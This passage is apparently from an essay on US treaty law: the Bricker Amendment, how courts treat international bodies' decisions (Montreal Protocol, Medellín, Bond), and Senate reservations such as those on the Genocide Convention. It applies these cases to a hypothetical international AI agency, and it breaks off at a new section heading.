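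Eisenhower had said before taking office that amending the Constitution was up to Congress, so he was slow to attack the amendment in public. He sent Dulles and Brownell to testify against it in April. Brownell told senators that one of the two groups behind the proposals wanted to keep treaties from covering domestic matters (Justice Department 1953). Dulles had the harder job of explaining away his speech from the year before. He promised that the administration would use the treaty power only within traditional limits.

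At a 1953 press conference recorded in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the president offered to support a simple statement that treaties could not override the Constitution, if it would quiet people's fears, but he refused anything that interfered with the separation of powers. Privately he thought such a statement pointless, because it would amend the Constitution to forbid violating the Constitution. William Knowland, the new Republican majority leader, offered a version similar to this statement in July, after the Judiciary Committee had approved the text with the "which clause".

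Bricker had most of the organized support. The ABA, the American Legion, the American Medical Association and the Veterans of Foreign Wars backed him, and a group called Vigilant Women for the Bricker Amendment collected more than half a million signatures. The dean of Harvard Law School and a retired Supreme Court justice organized a committee of prominent lawyers and politicians to oppose the amendment, and it used the delay before the Senate debate to campaign. On January 25, 1954, two days before the debate opened, Eisenhower wrote to Knowland that adopting the amendment would signal to friends and enemies abroad that the United States meant to give up its leadership.

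### Johnson and the George substitute

Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic minority leader, thought the amendment would cripple every future president, and he hoped to become president himself. He could not easily oppose it in public, because his main financial backers liked it and southern Democrats were under pressure from voters to support it. He therefore looked for a Democratic alternative that his members could vote for. Walter George of Georgia, a conservative whom both parties respected, agreed to sponsor one.

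By early 1954, only about 20 senators still firmly supported Bricker's original text, according to Time's *National Affairs*, though many more wanted some change. Negotiators for Bricker and the White House agreed on three of the four parts of George's draft. The fourth was probably the limit on executive agreements, since Eisenhower was willing to accept most of the rest. Time reported that the White House then rejected the draft and that George saw no more hope of compromise.

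Johnson took care not to look like an obstacle. When Knowland accused the Democrats of a filibuster, Johnson answered on February 25 that Republicans had scheduled the debate and done most of the talking, and that Democrats had been ready to vote for days (Congressional Record, 1954).

By then the Senate had accepted several changes that weakened the committee's text. Bricker moved to restore much of what he had wanted, but lost by 42 votes to 50, short of even a simple majority. Three of the Republican sponsors and 13 of the 19 Democratic sponsors voted no. The Council on Foreign Relations dates this vote to February 26, but Dielman's references to the Congressional Record suggest that it took place on February 25.

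On February 26 the Senate voted 61 to 30 to replace the weakened text with George's. That step needed only a simple majority, but the same 61 votes would give the amendment the two-thirds it needed on the final vote. Johnson had arranged for three Democrats to switch to no if he needed them. Then Knowland, who had just voted against George's text, announced that he would vote for it, and two other Republicans also switched to yes. One Republican switched to no, as did Johnson's three Democrats.

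The count stood at 60 to 30, exactly two-thirds. While other Democrats delayed the end of the vote, Johnson's aides went looking for Harley Kilgore, a West Virginia Democrat who had earlier voted no and gone back to his office. Kilgore came in and voted no, and the amendment failed 60 to 31. It would have passed if one opponent had switched, but not if one more supporter had come in to vote, because 61 is slightly less than two-thirds of 92.

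The same day, in a lecture published as *The American Constitution and the Treaty Making Power* (1954), the federal judge John J. Parker called the treaty power the greatest legal question facing the country. Even with one more vote in the Senate, the amendment would have needed approval from the House, which had not yet voted, and from 36 states. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the House and the states were likely to approve it, and given Bricker's support outside Washington it may be right.

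Dielman gives most of the credit for the defeat to Eisenhower's decision to oppose every version, but Robert Caro, Johnson's biographer, points out that there were too few Republican moderates and liberals for Eisenhower to win with them alone. The votes show that Eisenhower and Johnson needed each other. Fourteen Republicans voted no at the end, which is hard to imagine without the president's opposition, and Johnson turned most of the Democratic sponsors against the amendment. Johnson had also told Eisenhower privately in 1953 that the amendment could be beaten if the president came out against it.

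### What the administration gave up

To defeat the amendment, Eisenhower gave up American participation in the UN's human rights treaties. Dulles testified on April 6, 1953, that the administration did not intend to join any UN covenant on human rights or submit one to the Senate, and he said much the same about a convention on women's political rights. The testimony came almost a year before the vote, when the amendment still had its 64 sponsors, and it gave senators who mainly feared those treaties less reason to change the Constitution.

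The fight continued to affect human rights treaties after it ended. The Genocide Convention remained in committee, and the Senate did not approve it until 1986, 37 years after Truman submitted it. When President John F. Kennedy abandoned Dulles's policy and sent the Senate three minor human rights conventions, the Foreign Relations Committee declined to recommend two of them.

Bricker kept trying. According to Time's *The Constitution*, the Judiciary Committee approved a new version by 11 votes to 2 in 1956, with Everett Dirksen of Illinois as official sponsor and Bricker as the real author. The full Senate did not act on it. By then segregationists had a more urgent worry in Brown v. Board of Education, which the Supreme Court had decided three months after the 1954 vote. That ruling rested on the Fourteenth Amendment and did not rely on the UN.

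In Reid v. Covert (1957), the Supreme Court addressed the fear that international agreements could override constitutional rights. The case concerned two women who had killed their husbands, both servicemen, on American bases abroad. Military courts had convicted them without the jury a civilian court would have provided, and the government defended the trials partly by citing executive agreements with the host countries. The Court threw out the convictions. Justice Hugo Black, joined by three other justices, wrote that no agreement with a foreign country could free the government from the Constitution's prohibitions.

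Reid did not overturn Missouri v. Holland, which Black distinguished because the bird treaty had not violated any specific prohibition in the Constitution. Reid also left in place Belmont and Pink, which held that executive agreements override state law. If an AI treaty let foreign inspectors search a company's offices, the company could still invoke the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. A state defending its own AI law would be in a weaker position, because a statute carrying out the treaty could override that law.

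### Bricker's influence on later treaties

Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of foreign relations law, argued that Bricker had won even though his amendment failed. In *U.S. Ratification of Human Rights Conventions* (1995), he saw "the ghost of Senator Bricker" in the Senate's handling of human rights treaties. When the Senate approved these treaties, it attached conditions that kept them from changing American law, including declarations that courts could not apply them directly. Oona Hathaway, a Yale law professor quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Ghost of Senator Bricker* (2008), thinks the conditions have made the treaties almost impossible to enforce.

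The version of the amendment that Knowland offered in 1953 would have let the Senate decide, treaty by treaty, that a treaty needed an act of Congress to become domestic law. The Senate later adopted a very similar practice without any amendment. A majority of senators could do the same to an AI treaty, without the 64 votes that Bricker needed.

Henkin's argument is strongest for human rights treaties, though he may credit Bricker with a habit the Senate already had. Lodge's reservations to the Treaty of Versailles and the Senate's conditions on joining the World Court came decades earlier. The Bricker fight seems to have added the routine use of conditions to keep a treaty out of American courts. Dielman, by contrast, considers the movement's effects small, apart from keeping the Eisenhower administration out of the UN's human rights program.

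Bricker clearly lost on executive agreements. He wanted Congress to control them, and presidents still make far more of them than treaties. He also had little success against international organizations. In 1957 the Senate approved American membership in the International Atomic Energy Agency over his opposition.

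## Can a foreign majority's decision become American law?

The Senate votes only once on a treaty that creates an international organization, but the organization goes on making decisions for decades. If its members later tighten a rule by majority vote, the United States may acquire an obligation that no senator considered. American courts have generally refused to enforce such obligations domestically unless Congress has passed a statute allowing it.

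### How the parties change the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Senate approved it in 1988 with no votes against. Its parties can change it by amendment or by adjustment. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, so the Kigali Amendment had to go to the Senate. An adjustment changes the schedule for a chemical already on the list and binds every party without ratification.

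The parties must first try to agree on an adjustment by consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. It takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice. The United States has one vote and no veto, so other countries could in principle impose a faster phaseout on it. They appear never to have done so, because the parties have settled their adjustments by consensus.

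Congress wrote this procedure into American law in 1990, when it amended the Clean Air Act. The amended act defines the protocol to include adjustments the parties adopt, as the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, explained in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). If the parties adopt a faster schedule, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must speed up the American one. In 1990 Congress set 2000 as the deadline for ending production of most chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1992 the parties moved their own deadline to 1996, and the next year the EPA changed its rules to match.

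A vote abroad can therefore change what American companies may produce, but only if an American agency issues a rule under a law that Congress can repeal. Congress can also limit which foreign decisions the agency enforces. In 1997 the parties adjusted the protocol to require developed countries to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide, a gas that farmers inject into soil to kill pests, by 2005. Congress then told the EPA to follow the protocol's schedule as of October 21, 1998, and nothing stricter. A later, stricter adjustment might still have bound the United States internationally, but the EPA probably could not have enforced it without a new statute.

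### The methyl bromide case

The ban on methyl bromide allowed exemptions for "critical uses", in amounts agreed by the parties. For 2005, the United States asked for about 10,000 metric tons for 16 uses. The parties deadlocked in November 2003, and at a special meeting the following March they allowed 8,942 tons. Of this, 7,659 tons could be new production, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. They also agreed that governments should take available stocks into account when authorizing new production.

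The EPA allowed the full 7,659 tons, although the American stockpile seems to have been at least as large as the whole allowance for the year. It also let farmers and businesses without a critical use draw on the stockpile. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA had violated the parties' decisions. Its expert estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer.

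NRDC lost. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that the parties' decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. If they were law, he reasoned, Congress must either have delegated lawmaking to an international body or have let the parties amend a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's consent. He read the act as making the decisions political commitments for governments to enforce by negotiation, which let him avoid ruling on whether Congress could do either. He imagined a fuel-saving treaty with France and Germany whose members later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and thought nobody would believe that American law had changed.

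The case leaves much undecided. Both sides accepted that the decisions were not adjustments, so the D.C. Circuit did not have to consider whether courts could enforce adjustments, which Congress had expressly written into the act. The United States had also joined the consensus behind the decisions, so other countries had not imposed them over its objection. Harry Edwards, the third judge on the panel, agreed with the result but called the holding "precise and limited". He stressed that the court had not decided whether judgments of international tribunals bind the United States at home.

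Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a commentary published a week later, questioned whether such decisions are only political commitments. The doubt seems fair. Without the parties' decision, the ban would have applied in full from 2005. If the EPA had allowed 12,000 tons, NRDC could have argued that the agency had broken the protocol itself, which the act required it to respect. Randolph might have rejected that argument too, because he treated the exemption clause as an "agreement to agree", which courts usually do not enforce even in contract law.

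### Rulings of the International Court of Justice

Edwards's open question reached the Supreme Court in a death penalty case. Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, police must tell arrested foreigners that they may contact their consulate. Texas authorities did not tell José Medellín, a Mexican later sentenced to death there for murder. In 2004 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, ruled that the United States had violated the rights of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín. It held that they were entitled to a review of their convictions and sentences even if they had missed their chance under state rules. President George W. Bush wrote in a memorandum that state courts should comply, but the Texas courts refused.

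In March 2008, the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Texas in *Medellín v. Texas*. Nobody disputed that the United States was obliged under international law to obey the ICJ. But Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a treaty becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to carry it out or the treaty itself conveys an intention to be self-executing. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions. Roberts read this as a promise that governments would act rather than an instruction to their courts.

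Roberts also relied on the American veto. If a country ignores an ICJ judgment, the charter lets the other side appeal to the Security Council, where the United States can block any resolution. He argued that the president and the Senate had accepted the charter with this veto in mind. If American courts had to enforce the ICJ's judgments automatically, he wrote, "There would be nothing to veto." This argument would not apply to a treaty that gave the United States no veto, so that treaty's opponents would have to rely more on its wording or on a condition the Senate attached.

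Bush's memorandum also failed, because the president could not make the ICJ's judgment domestic law without Congress. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *International Law Experts Question Supreme Court Decision in Medellin Case*. In it, the lawyer Carolyn Lamm calls the outcome regrettable and sides with the dissent.

Justice Stephen Breyer and the two justices who joined his dissent would have enforced the ICJ's judgment. He worried that the ruling cast doubt on some 70 other treaties with similar dispute-settlement clauses. The majority answered that such judgments still bind the United States internationally and that Congress can give them effect at home by statute. Congress has done this for some investment disputes, where federal courts must enforce a tribunal's monetary award like a state court judgment. The Supreme Court also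 accepted that a clearly worded treaty could make a tribunal's rulings enforceable without a statute, as long as the arrangement was constitutional.

Some subjects probably need a statute, however clear the treaty is. Mulligan reports that lower courts have treated treaty provisions that spend money as non-self-executing, and have suggested the same for those that create crimes or raise taxes, because the Constitution leaves these powers to Congress. Without a statute, an international body therefore could not use Treasury money to pay its American inspectors or make disobeying its orders a federal crime.

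### How far an implementing statute reaches

Even when Congress passes a statute to carry out a treaty, courts may read it narrowly. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires member countries to make its ban part of their criminal law, and Congress did so in 1998 in words close to the treaty's. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, learned that her husband had fathered her closest friend's child. She went to the friend's home at least 24 times and spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and door knob, causing a minor burn on the friend's thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon and stealing mail, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

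Bond argued that the Constitution left such crimes to the states and that the justices should limit or overrule *Missouri v. Holland* if it let a treaty override that restriction on federal power. In June 2014 the Supreme Court threw out her chemical weapons conviction in *Bond v. United States* without deciding the constitutional issue. Roberts wrote that the states normally punish local crime, so courts need a clear indication that Congress meant to reach it. He found none in the 1998 statute and noted that the government's reading would make it a federal offense to poison goldfish with vinegar.

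Holland therefore survived. Dodge (2014), in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, counts only three justices who would have put enforceable limits on the treaty power and two who would have narrowed Congress's power to implement treaties. Bradley (2014), in *Bond, Clear Statement Requirements, and Political Process*, considers the decision important because the Court extended its demand for clarity from purely domestic cases to a statute that implements a treaty.

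Bond is probably a small obstacle to a law about large companies. Congress can state plainly which companies and activities the law covers, and its commerce power would usually be enough to support it. In Bond, the government had given up the commerce argument, so it had to depend on the treaty power.

### The argument over delegation

None of these cases settled whether Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body if it did so clearly. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, but courts let Congress delegate broadly to federal agencies as long as it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for breaking that rule since 1935.

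Bradley, a specialist in foreign relations law, argued in a 2003 article that international bodies deserve more suspicion than federal agencies. The president can dismiss the head of the EPA, and Congress can cut its budget, but neither has that power over other governments' delegates. Bradley proposed that courts presume an international body's decisions are not self-executing, so Congress would have to act before they changed domestic law, but he did not conclude that every delegation of power to such a body is invalid. The judges in the methyl bromide case and in Medellín reached results much like the ones he wanted.

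Edward Swaine, another law professor, defended international delegations in a 2004 article. He argued, roughly, that the Constitution limits delegation partly to keep power from being concentrated, and that sharing power with an international body disperses it. This argument works better against the fear of a too-powerful president than against Bradley's point about accountability. If foreign governments voted to close an American factory, its owner would have little reason to feel protected by the number of governments involved.

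Andrew Guzman and Jennifer Landsidle, by contrast, argued in 2008 that the debate concerned something that hardly exists. They found that governments rarely give international bodies real power to make law and usually keep some way to refuse their decisions. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments are one of the better counterexamples, but they cover only listed chemicals. Guzman and Landsidle's evidence is reassuring about existing organizations, but it cannot show how courts would treat a new one with broader powers.

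In Field v. Clark (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required the president to impose duties on sugar and other goods from countries that taxed American products unfairly. Congress had chosen the policy, and the conduct of foreign governments only triggered it. The Clean Air Act is similar because Congress decided to phase out the listed chemicals and let the schedule set by the parties to the Montreal Protocol affect the pace. A statute that ordered companies to obey whatever an international body decided would leave far more to foreign governments, and courts would have more reason to object.

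Congress has come closer to allowing this in trade. Under the North American trade agreements, panels of five people from two countries can replace American courts in reviewing certain import duties. Their rulings bind the American agencies involved, even if three of the panelists are foreign. In 1997, the D.C. Circuit rejected a constitutional challenge to the panels on procedural grounds, without ruling on the merits.

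The arrangement is safer if an American agency has the final say. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold a program that subsidizes phone and internet service. A private company works out much of what carriers must pay, but the Federal Communications Commission decides. The comparison is imperfect because that company takes orders from the commission, and an international body would not. Even so, the arrangement would be much easier to defend if the agency could reject the body's decisions than if it had to copy them.

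### What a limit on private companies would need

If an international body voted to limit how much of a product each company may make, an American company that ignored the limit would normally break no American law. To change that, Congress would have to make it unlawful to exceed the limit, choose an agency to enforce it, pay for inspectors and set penalties. The agency would turn each of the body's decisions into a rule, which companies could challenge in court. Even with a statute and staff already in place, the EPA took nine months to turn the March 2004 decision on methyl bromide by the parties to the Montreal Protocol into a final rule.

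Congress would also choose how closely the agency had to follow the body. If it required the agency to match every new limit, as it did for chlorofluorocarbons, the agency could have to enforce a limit that the United States had voted against. If it tied the agency to the limits in force on a certain date, as it did for methyl bromide, later votes would create obligations that no American agency could enforce. In either case, Congress could later pass a statute that conflicted with the treaty. American courts would apply the statute, but the United States would still be in breach of the treaty.

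The House has no vote on treaties, but it could also refuse to pass a law enforcing one that the Senate has approved. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison disagreed in 1796 about whether the House had to fund such a treaty, and Mulligan notes that no court has settled the point. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the statute to carry it out until October 1998.

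## Reservations and other conditions attached to treaties

The Senate has put conditions on its approval of treaties since 1795, when it accepted the Jay Treaty with Britain only if the two governments suspended part of an article about trade with the West Indies. Senators who distrusted an AI agency would probably try conditions first, since a condition needs only a simple majority. Conditions could keep the agency's decisions out of American courts, or keep American disputes away from its judges, but they could not stop other members from outvoting the United States.

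### Kinds of condition

A reservation changes US obligations under a treaty without changing its text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022). For example, when the Senate approved a treaty restricting incendiary weapons, it reserved the right to use them where that would reduce civilian casualties. In an understanding, the Senate specified that "armed conflict" in a convention on nuclear terrorism does not include riots. A declaration states a policy or a view, such as a view on whether courts can apply the treaty directly. A proviso usually concerns domestic procedure, such as a report the president must send to Congress.

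The president can suggest conditions when submitting a treaty, and any senator can propose one during the floor debate. More often, conditions come from the Foreign Relations Committee, according to *Conditions in U.S. Treaty Practice* (Buys, 2016).

The Senate can also demand an amendment, which changes the text of the treaty itself. The president then cannot ratify the treaty until he has reopened negotiations and the other parties have agreed to the change. In a bilateral treaty the other country may be willing to renegotiate, but in a treaty with a hundred parties the others will normally treat the demand as a rejection.

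Under international law, a statement that limits a country's obligations is a reservation, whatever the country calls it. Other countries rarely use the label "understanding". Buys found it on only 18 of 91 treaties with more than 150 parties each, and the United States had used it on 10 of those 18. Vague labels can lead to long disputes. In 1947 Congress approved the agreement on the UN's headquarters in New York with a statement that nothing in the agreement weakened the American right to control the entry of foreigners into US territory outside the headquarters district. The United States has relied on that statement since 1953 to refuse visas, but the UN has never accepted that the statement binds it.

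### What conditions do to presidents and courts

Presidents have sometimes tried to avoid publicizing a Senate condition. In 1976 the State Department left a Senate declaration about democracy in Spain out of the papers for a treaty with Spain because it was likely to cause offense. After senators protested, the department added the declaration as an annex. The Foreign Relations Committee now often specifies which conditions the president must send to other governments.

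Some conditions restrict the president for as long as the treaty lasts. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration claimed that the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses allowed it to develop and test new kinds of defense, which many senators believed the treaty banned. The Senate responded in 1988 when approving a treaty on medium-range missiles. It voted 72 to 27 to attach a condition that the United States must interpret the new treaty as the president and the Senate understood it when the Senate gave its consent. Adopting a different interpretation would require the Senate's consent or a new statute. Reagan protested but ratified the treaty. By 2001 the Senate was repeating the principle in every resolution of ratification, according to the Congressional Research Service.

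Under that condition, an American delegate to an AI agency could not agree to extend the word "inspection" to something the Senate had never discussed. The other members could still adopt the new meaning by vote, if the charter allowed it.

Lawyers disagree about how much force the milder conditions have. According to the American Law Institute's 1987 summary of foreign relations law, a president who ratifies a treaty must follow the Senate's understandings as well as its reservations. Stefan Riesenfeld and Frederick Abbott argued that courts need not follow the Senate's conditions, because the Senate can consent to a treaty but cannot make domestic law by itself. In 1898 the Supreme Court disregarded a Senate condition on an Indian treaty because the president had left it out of the published text and the tribes had no notice of it.

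Courts now usually follow the conditions the Senate attaches to treaties. For example, the Senate attached an understanding to the Convention against Torture that an act is torture only if the person "specifically intended" to cause severe pain or suffering, a requirement that does not appear in the treaty. Federal courts have applied this understanding, although the UN committee that monitors the convention asked the United States in 2014 to withdraw it.

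### How other countries respond

The rules on reservations date largely from 1951, when the International Court of Justice advised the UN General Assembly on whether countries could join the Genocide Convention without accepting all of it. The court said that a reservation had to be compatible with the convention's object and purpose, and that each member could judge this for itself. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties adopted a similar test. The United States has not joined that convention, but it treats most of its rules as binding custom.

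Under these rules, a country that says nothing for a year accepts the reservation. If it objects, the treaty normally still applies between the two countries, except for the provisions that the reservation affects. The objecting country can also refuse to let the treaty apply between them at all. The same treaty may therefore create different obligations between different pairs of members.

### The Genocide Convention

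The Genocide Convention shows what senators can get by holding out for conditions. After Truman submitted it in 1949, a subcommittee heard 45 witnesses and recommended approval, but the full committee did not act. *Genocide Convention* (Bite, 1985), a briefing for Congress, describes what followed. Richard Nixon asked the Senate to take up the convention again in 1970. Four days later, the American Bar Association repeated its opposition by only 130 votes to 126, and it reversed its position in 1976. The Senate first debated the convention in 1974. Supporters twice won 55 votes to end the debate, six and then seven short of the two-thirds required at the time.

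Ronald Reagan announced his support for the convention in September 1984. The committee approved it 17 to 0, but opponents were ready to filibuster in the last days of the session. The Senate instead voted 87 to 2 for a resolution that praised the convention's principles and promised to act quickly the next year.

In 1985 the new committee chairman, Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, refused to ask for floor time unless the committee accepted four more conditions that he and Helms wanted. The committee accepted them by 9 votes to 8, and two of them were reservations. Under one, nobody can bring the United States before the International Court of Justice in a dispute about the convention unless the United States consents to that case. Nicaragua was then suing the United States there over the mining of its harbors, and the administration accepted the reservation as the only way to win over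 the Senate. The other reservation states that the convention does not require or authorize anything prohibited by the Constitution "as interpreted by the United States".

The committee's majority defended the second reservation on the grounds that a country cannot use its own constitution to excuse breaking a treaty. The Genocide Convention requires its members to punish incitement to genocide. Without the reservation, the United States might be in breach if an American court found that the First Amendment protected a particular speech. Eight senators replied that no credible conflict with the Constitution had emerged in 36 years of legal analysis. They also warned that governments able to change their constitutions easily could copy the reservation to escape their obligations.

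The Senate approved the convention 83 to 11 on February 19, 1986. Another of the Senate's conditions made the president wait until Congress had passed a law against genocide, so the United States did not ratify until November 1988.

Twelve West European countries objected in writing to the reservation about the Constitution. The Netherlands and Mexico both objected to the one about the court. *Convention on the prevention and punishment of the crime of genocide*, a page of the Dutch government's treaty database, records that the Netherlands declared in 1966 that it would not consider any country with such a reservation a party to the convention. The Netherlands applied this to the United States. Mexico called the reservation invalid but added that the convention was still in force between Mexico and the United States.

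These objections had little practical effect on the United States. In 1999 Yugoslavia sued it under the convention over NATO's bombing campaign, and the court immediately dismissed the case because of the reservation. In 2006, in a case between Congo and Rwanda, the court ruled that such a reservation was compatible with the convention's purpose because it concerned only the court's jurisdiction and did not affect the duty to prevent and punish genocide. That ruling made the Dutch position hard to defend.

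### The Connally reservation

A reservation also works against the country that makes it. If the United States will not answer another member's genocide claim unless it consents to the case, that member need not answer an American claim without its own consent. The United States had already learned this from a condition it set in the 1940s.

In August 1946 the Senate considered accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in advance over legal disputes with any country that had done the same. The draft excluded disputes about domestic matters but left the court to decide which matters were domestic. Tom Connally, the Texas Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, proposed adding a few words that let the United States decide this itself. The Senate adopted his reservation by 51 votes to 12 and then approved the whole declaration by 60 to 2.

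Because the United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction only on a reciprocal basis, any country it sued could use Connally's words too. In 1955 Bulgarian fighters shot down an Israeli airliner, killing all 58 people on board, including several Americans. The United States sued in 1957. Bulgaria replied that the matter was domestic and that it had the right to decide that itself. American lawyers first argued that a country could not use the reservation arbitrarily, but in 1960 they gave up the argument and withdrew the case.

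France lost a case in the same way in 1957, when Norway used France's own similar reservation to defeat a French claim over unpaid loans. Hersch Lauterpacht, the British judge on the court, argued that a country that decides for itself whether it has an obligation has not really accepted one.

The reservation did not help much when the United States was the defendant, either. American lawyers did not invoke it against Nicaragua, presumably because it would have been hard to call the mining of a foreign harbor a domestic matter. In October 1985 the United States announced that it was withdrawing its 1946 declaration altogether.

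An AI treaty with a reservation like Connally's might exempt whatever the US government considered domestic, such as a training run in a Texas data center. China could then exempt its own training runs, which the treaty's American supporters had most wanted it to cover.

### The package on human rights treaties

Between 1990 and 1994 the Senate approved treaties on torture, civil and political rights, and racial discrimination, with similar sets of conditions. In *Treaties, Human Rights, and Conditional Consent* (2000), Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, another law professor, sorted these conditions into five kinds. Some reject a particular obligation, and others state how the United States interprets a vague term. A declaration prevents courts from applying the treaty directly, and an understanding leaves US states in charge of matters they normally handle. The last kind refuses the jurisdiction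 of the International Court of Justice or accepts it only case by case.

When the Senate approved the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it reserved the right to execute people for crimes they had committed before they turned 18. The Supreme Court held such executions unconstitutional in 2005, so the reservation no longer matters. The Senate also declared that the covenant's first 27 articles, which contain all the rights in it, are not self-executing. Congress has never passed a law specifically to carry them out, so Americans cannot win a lawsuit by showing that their rights under the covenant were violated. In 2004 the Supreme Court relied on the declaration when it refused to let a Mexican doctor base a claim for arbitrary detention on the covenant.

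A clear declaration would probably settle whether an AI treaty is self-executing, though some judges have maintained that courts should decide this for themselves. Lawyers would not have to argue about the treaty's wording, as they did in *Medellín*. The treaty's supporters would also lose little from it, since limits on private companies would almost certainly need a statute anyway.

The constitutional reservation to the Genocide Convention also became standard, though in a milder form. Senators who thought it would confuse other governments agreed to keep it as a proviso, which the president usually leaves out of the instrument of ratification. Of the 104 treaties that the Senate approved from 1997 to 2000, only the Convention on Nuclear Safety lacked the proviso.

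### How often the Senate attaches conditions

Kevin Kennedy, a law professor, studied bilateral and multilateral treaties from 1795 to 1990 and found that 15% had some kind of condition attached. The rate ranged from 9% to 18.8% across fifty-year periods, which he considered fairly constant. The political scientists David Auerswald and Forrest Maltzman counted only reservations and found them on 20% of 796 bilateral and multilateral treaties from 1947 to 2000. Reservations were more common on treaties about security or sovereignty, and senators would probably see a treaty creating an AI agency that way.

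Buys's count covers only 380 multilateral treaties that the United States joined between 1960 and 2009, and it includes understandings and declarations. Her chart breaks down 378 of the treaties by decade.

| Decade | Treaties joined | With conditions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 57 | 8 | 14% |
| 1970s | 88 | 10 | 11% |
| 1980s | 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 1990s | 105 | 23 | 22% |
| 2000s | 62 | 21 | 34% |

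Her text gives 11 to 12% for the 1960s and 1970s, slightly lower than the chart's numbers for the 1960s. She also gives an overall rate of 29%, but that figure seems to count treaties with both a reservation and a declaration twice. The chart's numbers add up to 79 treaties, or 21%.

Even 34% looks low for the 2000s, because by then the Senate was attaching its standard conditions to almost every treaty. Buys may have missed many conditions that presidents never sent abroad. Her list may also include agreements that did not go through the Senate. It has 44 energy agreements with no conditions, and several research agreements whose texts she could not find. Presidents usually make research agreements on their own authority. The upward trend seems believable, but the exact percentages are doubtful.

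Buys found conditions on 53% of human rights treaties but only 14% of trade treaties, and on none of 24 NATO agreements. She suggests that trade treaties have fewer because they are bargains, which conditions would upset. An AI treaty in which each country accepted limits because its rivals did would be the same kind of bargain.

### Membership with conditions

Bradley and Goldsmith defended the human rights package as a compromise between senators who wanted to join these treaties and senators who feared their effect on American law. The Senate had approved almost none of the major human rights treaties before it settled on the package, and it approved four between 1986 and 1994. Bradley and Goldsmith thought the conditions let the United States make a real commitment, because American law already protected most of the rights in the treaties.

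Henkin, who saw Bricker's influence in the same conditions, objected that a country that accepts only obligations its laws already meet has promised nothing. If every country did the same, he argued, the treaties would be futile. In 1985, some members of the Foreign Relations Committee similarly feared that the Helms and Lugar conditions would make ratification of the Genocide Convention an empty symbolic gesture.

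The history of that convention supports Bradley and Goldsmith, though not conclusively. It waited 36 years with only mild understandings attached, then passed easily nine months after the committee accepted the tougher conditions. But by then a popular conservative president also supported it, which could have been enough without the conditions. The Senate rejected the disabilities convention in 2012, however, even though its resolution had conditions, so even strong ones do not guarantee 67 votes.

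Henkin's objection is weaker where a treaty creates duties that a condition doesn't affect. For example, the United States still has to report to the UN's Human Rights Committee on civil and political rights, and the committee has publicly identified areas where the country falls short. An AI agency would need inspections as well as reports. If the Senate reserved the right to refuse inspectors, the United States could join, but other governments would have little reason to let inspectors into their own data centers.

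### Treaties that forbid reservations

Treaty negotiators can include a clause that forbids reservations. The Foreign Relations Committee has complained repeatedly that such clauses keep the Senate from doing its constitutional duty. It has still recommended treaties that contain them, including the 1992 framework convention on climate change, while insisting that its approval set no precedent.

Buys found 59 treaties that forbid reservations among those the United States had joined, most often on trade, shipping and intellectual property. Her data leave out the treaties the country never joined, so they cannot show how much such a ban hurts a treaty's chances. The Law of the Sea convention and the nuclear test ban also forbid reservations, and the United States has ratified neither, but both had opponents with other objections. The United States has not ratified the conventions on disabilities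 and on discrimination against women either, though both allow reservations. A ban on reservations probably loses votes mainly when a few undecided senators want one particular change.

When a treaty forbids reservations, the Senate can often get around the ban by attaching other kinds of conditions. The UN convention on desertification forbids reservations, but the United States attached an understanding that it does not accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow reservations to its articles, and the Senate approved it with 28 conditions. Other parties to these treaties could argue that some of these conditions are in effect reservations.

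### Why a reservation cannot create a veto

A reservation changes one country's obligations to the others, but it can't change the voting rule in an organization's charter. That rule determines what the organization can do to all its members, so changing it takes an amendment that the other members accept. Suppose an AI agency could limit the size of training runs by a two-thirds vote, and the Senate approved its charter with a reservation that no limit would apply to the United States unless the United States had voted for it. At best, this would exempt the United States. The agency could still adopt a limit that bound Britain and Japan, which the United States could have blocked if it had a veto.

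The other members might well refuse the exemption. Under the Vienna Convention, a reservation to an international organization's charter needs the organization's acceptance unless the charter provides otherwise, so the United States could not rely on a few friendly governments to accept it individually. China would want the same exemption, and an agency that could not limit either country would have little to do.

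The Senate came closest to a veto by reservation in 1926, with its condition on the World Court's advisory opinions. That condition would have changed what the court could do for its other members, so it could not take effect without their agreement.

The Senate can control how American officials vote. When it approved the Open Skies Treaty in 1993, which lets countries fly unarmed observation planes over one another, it barred the president from agreeing to better sensors until 30 days after he had notified the Senate. The treaty's commission decides by consensus, so delaying the American delegate could delay the decision. In an AI agency that decided by majority vote, the other members could go ahead without the United States.

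## International agencies the Senate accepted without a veto

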